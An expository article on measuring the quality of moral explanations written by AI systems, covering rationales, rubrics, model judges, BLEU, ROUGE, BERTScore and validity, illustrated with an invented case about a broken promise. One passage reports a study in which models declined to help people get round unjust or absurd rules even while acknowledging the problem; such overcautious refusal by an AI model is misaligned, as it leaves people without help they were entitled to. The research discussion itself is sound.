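# Measuring the quality of moral explanations written by AI systems

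## Moral rationales and rules, and how they are scored

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give reasons for moral judgments, advise people on dilemmas and state short rules of conduct. Any such text is a normative explanation, a text that gives reasons why something is right, wrong, required or permitted, or that states a rule. Measuring the quality of these explanations is a special case of an older problem in computer science, evaluating natural language generation (text written by programs). Moral explanations are harder to evaluate than most generated text. An evaluator can check a weather report against data, but two people who agree that an act was wrong may still disagree about which reason is better.

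### Verdicts, rationales, rules and advice

Ana promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday evening someone offers her a ticket for a concert at the same hour, and she cancels. A language model that has to judge her conduct may output only a verdict, the bare moral judgment: "Ana acted wrongly." It may also output a rationale, the free-text reasons for the verdict. A good one might run:

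> The friend planned the move around Ana's promise and now has one evening to find someone else. A concert is a pleasure she could have given up, not an emergency, so it did not release her from her promise.

Another rationale for the same verdict reads just as smoothly:

> Friendship is among the most meaningful parts of life, and the choices people make can affect it deeply. Ana's choice was wrong because it was not the right way to treat someone who matters to her.

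This explanation gives no real reason. Its first sentence would suit almost any story about friends, and its second mostly restates the verdict. People also write explanations like this. For the dataset in *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), human annotators judged actions in pictured situations and explained their judgments, and another worker then reviewed each explanation. One example of an explanation to reject justifies reading in any situation because "reading a book is always great".

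A rule of thumb is shorter and more general, such as "It is wrong to break a promise to a friend." Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 292,000 of these from paid online workers, who wrote them in response to 104,000 everyday situations. Each rule had to combine a judgment with an action, make sense without the story behind it, and be general enough to cover other cases. The instructions in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), a similar collection about chatbot answers, rule out factual claims such as "Studies suggest 95% of kids misbehave at least once per day" because they contain no judgment of right or wrong.

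Several conflicting rules can apply to one situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list rules against injuring people, stealing, and betraying a friend, along with "It is OK to want to take revenge". A small change in the facts can also reverse a verdict. For example, few people would blame Ana if she had cancelled to take her brother to hospital. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) pairs 115,000 actions with contexts that make them more or less acceptable, and gives a rationale for each shift.

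Long-form advice is the least structured of these forms. If Ana writes to a chatbot before she cancels, a useful reply might run to several paragraphs and cover whether anyone else can carry boxes, whether she could ask the friend to release her, and what she would owe the friend if she went to the concert anyway. It may contain rationales and rules, and it may reasonably withhold a verdict.

People often ask chatbots for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude. In about 6% of those left after filtering for unique users, some 38,000 conversations, people asked for personal guidance. The paper sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, but health, careers, relationships and money made up three-quarters. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, found that 27% of Americans take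 personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, a broad category that includes entertainment. Nearly 60% of the regular users among them called the chatbots very or moderately helpful for personal decisions. Anthropic concedes that how to measure good guidance remains an open question.

Decisions about online content also come with reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and the form has free-text fields for the explanation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its moderation database. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two moderation models that read a platform's policy and a piece of content, then output a classification and their reasoning. In its internal evaluation, OpenAI counted an output as accurate if the labels were right under every policy, so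 the accuracy figure does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

Refusals are a third source. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models mostly justify their refusals in ethical terms. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of cases, while GPT-4o and two other older models mostly refused without giving any reason. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help. A score based only on whether the model refused would not distinguish those answers from refusals that showed no sign of recognising the problem with the rule. Likewise, Ana's two rationales earn identical marks if only the verdict counts.

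### Four ways to score the text

The oldest automatic method compares the generated text with a reference answer that a person wrote for the same case. A word-overlap score, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. An embedding score, such as BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings, so a paraphrase can still count as a match. If the reference is "It is wrong to break a promise to a friend," the opposite judgment, "It is fine to break a promise to a friend," shares nine of its ten words, while a similar judgment, "You should keep your word," shares none.

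Researchers can instead ask people to judge the rationales. A rater reads Ana's case and either scores one rationale from 1 to 5 or picks the better of two. The choice of question matters a great deal, because a rater may answer "Is this relevant?", "Does this convince you?" and "Do you agree?" differently for the same text.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each of which a text either meets or fails. For Ana's case, an expert might give three points for noting that the friend relied on the promise, two for explaining why a concert is no excuse, and one for suggesting how to make amends. The good rationale above would get five of the six points, and the fluent one would get zero.

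A model judge is a language model that grades the text. The researcher's prompt contains the case, the text and some instructions, and the model outputs a mark or a preference between two texts. The prompt can also include a reference text or a rubric, but neither is required. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the practice, traces its appeal to training on human feedback, which taught models to write like people and match their preferences, and so made them seem plausible substitutes for human raters.

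### Testing the scores

All of these methods produce a score, and testing whether that score is any good is called meta-evaluation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers take texts from several systems, have people rate them, compute the automatic scores for the same texts, and check how well the scores correlate with the ratings.

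Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If $x_i$ is the metric's score for text $i$ and $z_i$ the human rating,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(z_i-\bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (z_i-\bar{z})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. A rank correlation uses only the order. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks, and Kendall's takes every pair of texts and subtracts the share that the metric orders wrongly from the share that it orders rightly.

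Forbes and colleagues published figures that show the difference on moral text. They trained several models, all of them long outdated, to write rules of thumb. They reported each model's BLEU score against human-written rules, and how relevant people rated its rules to the situation on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Model | BLEU | Human relevance rating |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 10.79 | 2.78 |
| BART | 6.65 | 2.60 |
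| GPT-2 XL | 6.53 | 2.53 |
| GPT | 5.41 | 2.23 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4.97 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 XL without pre-training | 4.39 | 1.37 |

The BLEU and relevance columns put the six models in the same order, so both rank correlations are exactly 1. Pearson's correlation is only about 0.78, because T5's lead in BLEU is far larger than its lead in relevance. The order matches only for relevance. The researchers wanted rules with particular features, such as a given moral theme, and T5 came last of the six on an automatic check of those features.

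These are averages over whole systems. A metric can rank systems correctly (the system level) and still fail to rank individual texts correctly (the item level). In this invented example, three systems each write one rationale for each of four dilemmas, beginning with Ana's. Each cell gives the human rating (1 to 5) followed by the metric's score (0 to 100).

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
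| Ana's promise | 5 / 50 | 3 / 40 | 1 / 60 |
| Dilemma 2 | 5 / 60 | 1 / 50 | 3 / 40 |
| Dilemma 3 | 1 / 60 | 5 / 50 | 3 / 40 |
| Dilemma 4 | 5 / 50 | 3 / 60 | 1 / 40 |
| Average | 4 / 55 | 3 / 50 | 2 / 45 |

The metric's average scores rank the three systems in the same order as people's ratings do (A, B, C), with a correlation of 1. Within individual dilemmas, the metric does no better than chance. Each of the four dilemmas allows three comparisons between two texts, and the metric gets six of the twelve right. Its correlations within the dilemmas are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which average to zero. In Ana's case, it gives its highest score to the rationale that people liked least. These errors on single texts cancel out in the averages. With only three systems, even a metric that ordered them at random would get the right order one time in six.

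Which level matters depends on the use. A developer picking the better of two models needs a metric to work only at the system level. But Dai and colleagues point out that developers also use metrics to filter training data, choose among candidate outputs and reward a model during training, and these uses require a metric to work on single texts. BLEU's designers meant it for whole systems. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, quotes an earlier study's statement that metrics like BLEU "are not intended to be meaningful for individual sentences".

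Her own experiment shows how much the choice between system level and sentence level can change a result. She compared BLEU and two related metrics with human ratings of the outputs of nine systems that turn database entries into sentences, using 223 inputs. At the system level, with nine data points, only one correlation between a metric and a human rating was statistically significant. At the sentence level, all of them were, with values from 0.49 to 0.73. The two results do not contradict each other, because significance is easier to reach with some 2,000 texts than with nine averages, but either result alone would mislead a reader.

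Correlation suits marks on a scale. When raters assign labels, researchers count agreements, and the raw count flatters. Say two raters each call 90 of 100 rationales adequate, and they give the same label to 84. Had they handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 82% anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa takes out this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

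Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters had called half of the texts adequate, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers often measure disagreement by squaring the difference between two ratings, so a 4 and a 5 give 1, while a 1 and a 5 give 16. If the squared difference averages 0.5 for two ratings of the same text and 2 for two ratings drawn from the whole pool, alpha is 0.75.

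People disagree about moral texts, so a metric should be judged against how well human raters agree with each other, which is known as the human ceiling. If two raters' marks correlate at 0.6, a metric that correlates with either of them at 0.55 does about as well as another person would. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside ethics. The study used language models to extract facts from thousands of research papers and had people annotate 110 of the papers by hand. When asked whether a paper dealt with text generation, two people agreed on 82% of papers and the models matched the final human labels on 77%, five points below the human ceiling. When asked whether a paper used a model judge, two people agreed on 89% and the models matched the final labels on 95%. Models can therefore exceed the ceiling, at least when a third person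 has settled the disputes and the final labels contain less noise than one rater's. When raters barely agree with each other, a metric can reach the ceiling and still agree very little with human judgments.

### From word overlap to model judges

Formal testing of generated text is fairly recent. In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) reviewed the 25 papers from the field's main conference in 1990 and found that none contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, BLEU had effectively become the standard for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both were inexpensive and repeatable, and their use spread to tasks they weren't designed for.

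*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a system. About 94% used automatic metrics and about 57% used human evaluation. BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common metrics, and in 77% of the cases where a paper used a metric, it gave no reason for choosing it. Most papers either had no human ratings or did not relate them to the automatic scores. Adding more metrics of the same kind would not have helped much. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) combined all its automatic metrics into one predictor of human ratings, using data from dialogue, summaries, translation and image captions. The predictor's correlation with those ratings rarely passed 0.4.

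As models improved, human-written reference texts became a less suitable standard. Reiter argues that scoring a generated text by its similarity to a human-written one makes no sense if the generated text may be better. Researchers quickly turned to models as judges instead. In the 3,334 papers that Yang and colleagues analysed, the share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%. Papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely than others to report human ratings as well, so model judges did not simply replace human raters.

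Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, only 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human judgments. A paper that skips this step has to rely on a test from other work, often on another kind of text, and such results generalize poorly. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which two families of metrics correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news summaries and at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical ones. A judge that does well on news summaries may therefore be a poor measure of rationales for Ana's case. Many papers could have made the comparison with almost no extra work, because 179 had both a model judge and human ratings but didn't report how they compared, and about three-quarters of those had applied both to at least one shared criterion.

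## What quality means and what a valid measure must show

Testing a score requires deciding which quality it should measure. A score that perfectly matches people's ratings of the clarity of Ana's rationales may be useless for telling good reasons from bad ones.

### Seven qualities

The quality of a moral explanation can mean several things. The explanation can be clearly written, give reasons that are relevant to the case, and cover the considerations that matter. Its verdict can follow from those reasons, and its moral premises can be ones that a reader has good grounds to accept. It can also be persuasive, which research on AI explanations calls plausibility, or faithful, meaning that it states what actually led the model to its verdict.

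These qualities come apart easily. The invented rationales below all support the verdict that Ana acted wrongly.

| Rationale | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|
| "freind was counting on her + no time now to find sombody else. concert isnt a emergency" | Relevance, inference | Clear writing |
| "The friend relied on Ana. The concert may never come round again. Other helpers may be free. Ana acted wrongly." | Coverage | Inference: no reason why the friend's reliance outweighs the rest |
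| "Breaking a promise is always wrong, whatever the reason. Ana broke a promise, so she acted wrongly." | Inference | Moral premise: it also condemns cancelling to take a brother to hospital |
| "Picture the friend at midnight, crying among her boxes, while Ana dances." | Persuasiveness | Relevance: the tears and the midnight are made up |

The table omits faithfulness because readers can't judge it from the text alone. Suppose a model outputs "wrong" for every story with a broken promise, then writes that a concert is no emergency. That is a decent reason, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its verdict, since the model would also have output "wrong" for the hospital trip. A researcher has to change the case and run the model again to discover this.

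A single mark from 1 to 5 combines all of this, so two raters can give the same mark for different reasons. One may give the misspelled rationale a 3 for its spelling, and another may give it a 3 because it never mentions making amends.

### The Wachsmuth taxonomy

Researchers who build programs to analyse debates and essays have already classified most of these qualities. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) merges the existing theories into fifteen dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other fourteen fall under three traditional headings.

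| Aspect | Main dimension | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness: the text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness: the text helps to settle the issue in a way its audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

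"Local" refers to a single argument and "global" to its place in the wider debate. The good rationale for Ana's case is locally sufficient, since the friend's reliance and the weak excuse support the verdict. It is not globally sufficient, because it doesn't answer foreseeable objections, such as that the friend may have had plenty of other helpers.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes the scheme as the most commonly adopted, and in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) models compare arguments under the same three headings. But applying it is hard. When three experts scored 320 posts from debate websites on every dimension, from 1 to 3, even the pair who agreed best reached an alpha of only 0.51 on overall quality and 0.26 on emotional appeal. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) reanalysed the scores in *The Shift from Logic to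 Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* and found that one expert had given the local and global versions of each component the same score more than 80% of the time. They suspect that raters who see an argument without its debate imagine a debate of their own.

The taxonomy has some gaps when applied to moral argument. Classical logic requires true premises, whereas Wachsmuth and colleagues ask for premises that are "rationally worthy of being believed", because they hold that truth is often unclear. Ivanova and Gubelmann object that acceptability depends on the audience, and they would remove it from logic altogether. This objection is stronger for moral premises than for most others. Some audiences would readily accept that a promise to a friend binds nobody, and only the word "rationally" in the definition keeps that premise from counting as acceptable.

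The taxonomy also does not cover noticing which facts matter morally, because a debate topic comes with its issue already stated. It omits faithfulness and whether the writer would apply the same reasons to a similar case.

Going back to strict logic would not close these gaps. Ivanova and Gubelmann give the example "All cats are mammals, therefore, all cats are mammals". This argument is technically sound because its premise is true and guarantees its conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to believe anything new. The fluent rationale that Ana's choice was wrong because it was "not the right way" to treat a friend has the same defect.

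### Reliability

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. It is valid if it captures the quality it is said to capture. A rationale's word count, for example, is perfectly reliable but is not a valid measure of most of the qualities above.

Testing reliability is fairly mechanical. For a model judge, a researcher can grade the same rationale ten times, reword the instructions, or substitute a different judge, and see how far the marks move. For human ratings, a second group of raters does the same job. The result matters for everything that follows, because noise lowers correlations. In classical test theory,

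$$r_{xy} = \rho_{xy}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{xy}$ is the correlation one expects to observe between a metric and a rater, $\rho_{xy}$ is the correlation they would have without noise, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities.

If the correlation of 0.6 between the two raters' marks is taken as the reliability of one rater, a noise-free metric that captured exactly what the raters have in common would correlate with either of them at √0.6, or about 0.77. A metric can therefore agree with a rater more closely than the other rater does just by being less noisy, without any better insight into ethics. For the metric that reached 0.55, the formula gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.71, which leaves about half of the variance in what the raters share unexplained. If both raters favor long texts, that bias is also part of what they share.

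### Evidence of validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models, when they needed to validate tests of qualities they couldn't measure directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that a theory of the quality should predict how test scores relate to other observations, and that researchers validate the test by checking those predictions. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault.

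Messick (1989), in *Validity*, argued that people validate an interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. He said a test can go wrong by leaving out part of the quality or by responding to something that is not part of it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this framework to computer systems that score people for things like credit risk, where designers often treat the number as the quality itself. The same kinds of evidence apply to a score for moral explanations.

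The first thing to check is content, meaning whether the score covers the parts of the quality. In Ana's case, if the sentence about the friend's reliance is deleted from the good rationale, its score for coverage should fall. If "a concert is not an emergency" is replaced with a remark about the weather, its score for relevance should fall. A rubric that gives points for reliance, excuse and amends but none for acceptable moral premises would pass both tests and still be incomplete, because the "always wrong, whatever the reason" rationale could get full marks if a few sentences were added to it.

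Researchers can also compare the score with an independent criterion, such as marks from ethicists who don't know the score or who wrote the explanation. This is ordinary meta-evaluation, and its results can carry over poorly, as the example of news and biomedical summaries showed. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, report that the simplest version of ROUGE was the weakest version in one such comparison and the best in another. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's. Their models rated scenarios, not explanations, but a judge tested only on well-known dilemmas may also agree less with people on new cases. Researchers can check this by writing new cases,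 collecting new ratings and seeing whether the agreement holds.

Two measures of the same quality should also agree when they use different methods. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, found that theory-based absolute ratings of arguments correlated with practical judgments about which of two arguments is better. Tests of moral values in models have agreed less. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long superseded, answered a questionnaire about abstract values and responded to a set of concrete cases. The questionnaire and the cases came from the same psychological theory. The models were consistent within each instrument, but their answers to the two instruments shared 1–10% of their variance, compared with 17–38% for people. Cronbach and Meehl's ambiguity applies here, since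 either the instruments do not measure values in a model or those models had no stable values to measure.

A valid score must also not depend on things it isn't meant to measure, most obviously length. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' marks for the debate posts. Always guessing the average mark gave a mean error of 0.45 on the three-point scale for overall quality. A model using counts of characters, words, sentences and similar units had a mean error of 0.36, slightly lower than the 0.37 for a model using all eight types of text feature. They accept that a good argument may need some length, for example to rebut an objection, but conclude that the length bias calls the validity of the experts' marks into question.

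Surface features also affect how people judge moral texts. *A moral Turing test* found that typos, response length and first-person pronouns influenced whether participants agreed with a justification or took it for machine-written. Participants also agreed less with judgments they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them. Researchers can easily test a score for similar effects by padding Ana's good rationale with harmless filler, adding spelling mistakes, or changing the stated author. Only a score for clear writing may change in response to the filler or spelling mistakes, and no score should change with the stated author.

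The qualities themselves are harder to separate. In the debate corpus, a single rater's marks for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81 on average, but the two raters who agreed most on cogency reached an alpha of only 0.44. Alpha and correlation are different statistics, but a gap that large suggests that a rater's cogency mark predicts the same rater's effectiveness mark better than it predicts another rater's cogency mark. Wachsmuth and colleagues read the high correlations as support for their taxonomy, because good logic is one means of persuasion. That is possible, but the correlations would also be high if a rater's general impression of an argument influenced all of that rater's marks for it.

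Messick counted the effects of using a score as part of its validity. A score may track quality well in texts that were not written to score highly, then stop tracking it once developers train on it. If mentioning the friend's reliance earns three points, a model trained on the score will learn to mention reliance whether or not anyone in the story relied on anything. Developers can check for this problem before training. They can generate a hundred rationales per case, keep the one with the highest score, and have people who do not know the scores compare it with one picked at random. If the top-scoring rationales out of a hundred are no better than the top-scoring ones out of five, the score has stopped being useful in the range where a developer would rely on it.

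### When reasonable people disagree

All of these tests need some standard of good moral reasoning, which raises a difficulty that translation and summaries don't.

1. On many moral questions, reasonable people reach different verdicts, or the same verdict for different reasons.
2. For those questions, no reference text is the uniquely correct one.
3. A score needs a standard all the same, so its designers take one from majority opinion, from experts, or from their own view of which arguments are sound.
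4. These standards can conflict.
5. So a high score shows closeness to the chosen standard, which may or may not be quality.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, defend the opening premise by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. They hold that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, except in extreme cases. The step to the second premise is weaker, because people also disagree about questions that have a correct answer, so disagreement alone does not prove that there is none. But measurement only requires the more modest claim that evaluators have no agreed way to establish the correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues say something close to this when they call ground truth "an unattainable goal".

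Majorities can be wrong, and taking their view as the standard also raises a problem of consistency. Snoswell and colleagues point to a result in the theory of collective choice, which shows that combining consistent individual judgments can produce an inconsistent set of group judgments. Ana's case shows how. Suppose three raters all hold that she acted wrongly if and only if both her friend relied on the promise and a concert is too weak an excuse.

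| | The friend relied on the promise | A concert is too weak an excuse | Ana acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but none would endorse a reference text assembled from the majority's answers, because it would state that both reasons for condemning Ana hold and then conclude that she should be acquitted.

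Using experts does not eliminate disagreement. Wachsmuth and Werner measured how much each of the three experts who rated the debate posts differed from the majority score, and on five dimensions one expert differed from it more than their simple text-based program did. Designers who rely on their own sense of soundness can check whether a verdict follows from its premises, but they have to take a moral position to say whether the premises are acceptable.

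One reply is to grade the reasoning and not the conclusion. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) sets out to do this. The approach works well for relevance, consistency and inference. It can also be tested by writing an equally careful defence of Ana ("She gave a day's notice, and someone else can carry boxes, but the concert is on one night only") and checking whether it scores as well as the case against her. The approach stops working when the grader has to judge how much weight a consideration deserves. Whether one evening's notice is enough is part of the reasoning, but it is also what the two sides disagree about.

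Another option is to accept several good answers. The evaluator can collect many reference texts and credit a rationale for matching any of them, or check only whether a verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could hold. A defensible minority view then doesn't lose points, but someone still has to decide what the range includes, and the evaluator will mark a good argument as an error if no contributor thought of it.

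The evaluator can also grade an explanation against a stated moral theory. A utilitarian explanation of Ana's case should account for the effects on everyone involved, including the pleasure of the concert. A Kantian one should address whether she could will that everyone cancel on such grounds. Readers can then inspect the criteria, and graders can apply the theory even if they reject it. But the grade only measures how well the explanation applies the theory, so a flawless application of a bad theory gets full marks. Sensible advice to a friend also seldom sticks to one theory. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to work with a range of theories because there are many good ones and no definitive way to choose among them.

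Each reply makes the meaning of a score more specific, though none restores a single correct answer. By Messick's standard this is an improvement, because evidence can contradict a specific interpretation.

### What researchers have tested so far

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with a ground truth, such as crowdworkers' answers or expert opinion. Ten (15%) assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, meaning within acceptable bounds even if they matched no particular answer.

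Explanations got less attention in the 69 papers surveyed. Thirty-three (48%) asked models to justify their verdicts, and 27 (39%) evaluated the quality of the reasoning, nearly always with human assessors. According to the survey, these evaluations were often nominal checks for consistency and made-up facts, or subjective impressions of quality. None of the papers investigated whether a model's justification was the actual basis for its verdict.

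Snoswell and colleagues propose replacing ground truth with the standards that people in a plural society hold each other to. By these standards, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes reasonable mistakes. To assess the justifications, they suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing a model with human experts at each step. Unlike a single overall score, this would at least show where an explanation fails.

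The survey's other main criticism is that nearly all the papers used short scenarios in which the researcher had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which it likens to doing 99% of the work for the model. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, tested how much difference this makes. Models generally did better than people without training in ethics on standard vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date. Standard vignettes still can't measure whether a newer model would find the relevant facts, because the vignettes supply them.

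Others think the pessimism is out of date. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that a current model will almost certainly give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how the answers read. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, separates that from competence. According to a summary by UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, the paper defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

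Models are trained on the classic dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar case may be memorized. Haas and colleagues therefore call for new cases that a model cannot have seen and whose expected answer it cannot guess. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each case in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They propose systematically varying both the morally relevant and the morally irrelevant details of a case. They do not expect a clever test to solve the problem of disagreement between cultures, and they suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

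In Ana's case, replacing the concert with a trip to hospital should change both the verdict and the reasons, but they should stay the same if everything moves from Saturday to Sunday. Variants like these test the model, and they can also test a score. If we attach the good rationale, word for word, to the hospital version of the story, its claim that Ana had no emergency becomes false, so the score should drop. If it doesn't, the score isn't measuring how well the reasons fit the case.

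Whether an evaluator needs to test a model for competence in this sense depends on what the score is for. Someone reading a single piece of advice can weigh the reasons it gives, and those reasons are no worse if the model would have said the same about any broken promise. A hospital that plans to let a model help allocate organs, to use the news service's example, needs to know how the model will handle future patients. A well-argued explanation of a past case is weak evidence of that.

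## Scores that compare a text with a reference

A rule that means the opposite of the reference can share more words with it than a rule that agrees with it. The formulas for the most common scores show how badly this overlap can mislead an evaluator.

### BLEU and ROUGE

The reference "it is wrong to break a promise to a friend" has ten words. The candidate "it is fine to break a promise to a friend" contradicts it. The candidates "breaking a promise to a friend is wrong" and "you should keep your word to people who rely on you" agree with it.

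BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, it computes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

The minimum stops a candidate from earning credit by repetition. The reference contains "a" twice, so the candidate "a a a a" gets 2/4 for single words and not 4/4. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, since a very short candidate can easily have a high share of matches:

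$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c \ge r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c < r\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. In the contradicting candidate, the word "fine" prevents one of ten single words, two of nine pairs, three of eight triples and three of seven four-word sequences from matching the reference. There is no brevity penalty, so BLEU is (9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) = 0.25^(1/4), or about 0.71.

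"Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong" has shares of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, with a geometric mean of 0.59. The penalty for being two words shorter than the reference multiplies this by 0.78, giving a score of 0.46. The candidate about keeping your word has no pair of words in common with the reference, so it scores zero, though many programs add a small constant to avoid exact zeros. When researchers score a whole system, they add up the counts for all its texts before dividing, and they often multiply the result by 100.

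ROUGE comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 looks only at single words. If the texts share $m$ words, with repeats limited as in BLEU, precision is $m/c$, recall is $m/r$, and the usual combination of the two is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The contradicting candidate gets 18/20 = 0.90 on both scores. "Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong" shares seven words with the reference, but only five of them ("a promise to a friend") are in the same order.

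| Candidate | Agrees with the reference | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is fine to break a promise to a friend | No | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong | Yes | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| You should keep your word to people who rely on you | Yes | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All three scores rank the only wrong answer highest. ROUGE-1 gives "wrong" the same weight as "it". In BLEU, a word's weight depends on its position, because a word in the middle belongs to more sequences than one at the end. Replacing "promise" with the near-synonym "vow" lowers BLEU to 0.66, more than reversing the verdict does.

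### BERTScore and other embedding scores

Embedding scores should handle "vow" better than exact matching does. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) from the sentence around it. "Word" therefore gets different numbers in "keep your word" than in "a seven-letter word", and in the first phrase its numbers may be closer to those for "promise".

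The method first scales every embedding to length 1, so that multiplying two of them gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It then finds the best match in the candidate for each token of the reference, and the best match in the reference for each token of the candidate. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference tokens and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for the candidate tokens,

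$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaging creates the same problem as in ROUGE. Suppose nine tokens of the contradicting candidate match their counterparts at 0.98. Even if "fine" had a similarity of 0 with everything in the reference, the average would be 0.88. In practice it would be higher, because "fine" and "wrong" occur in similar sentences and so tend to have similar embeddings. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives an example of two sentences that differ only in "happiness" and "anger" and have a BERTScore of 0.85.

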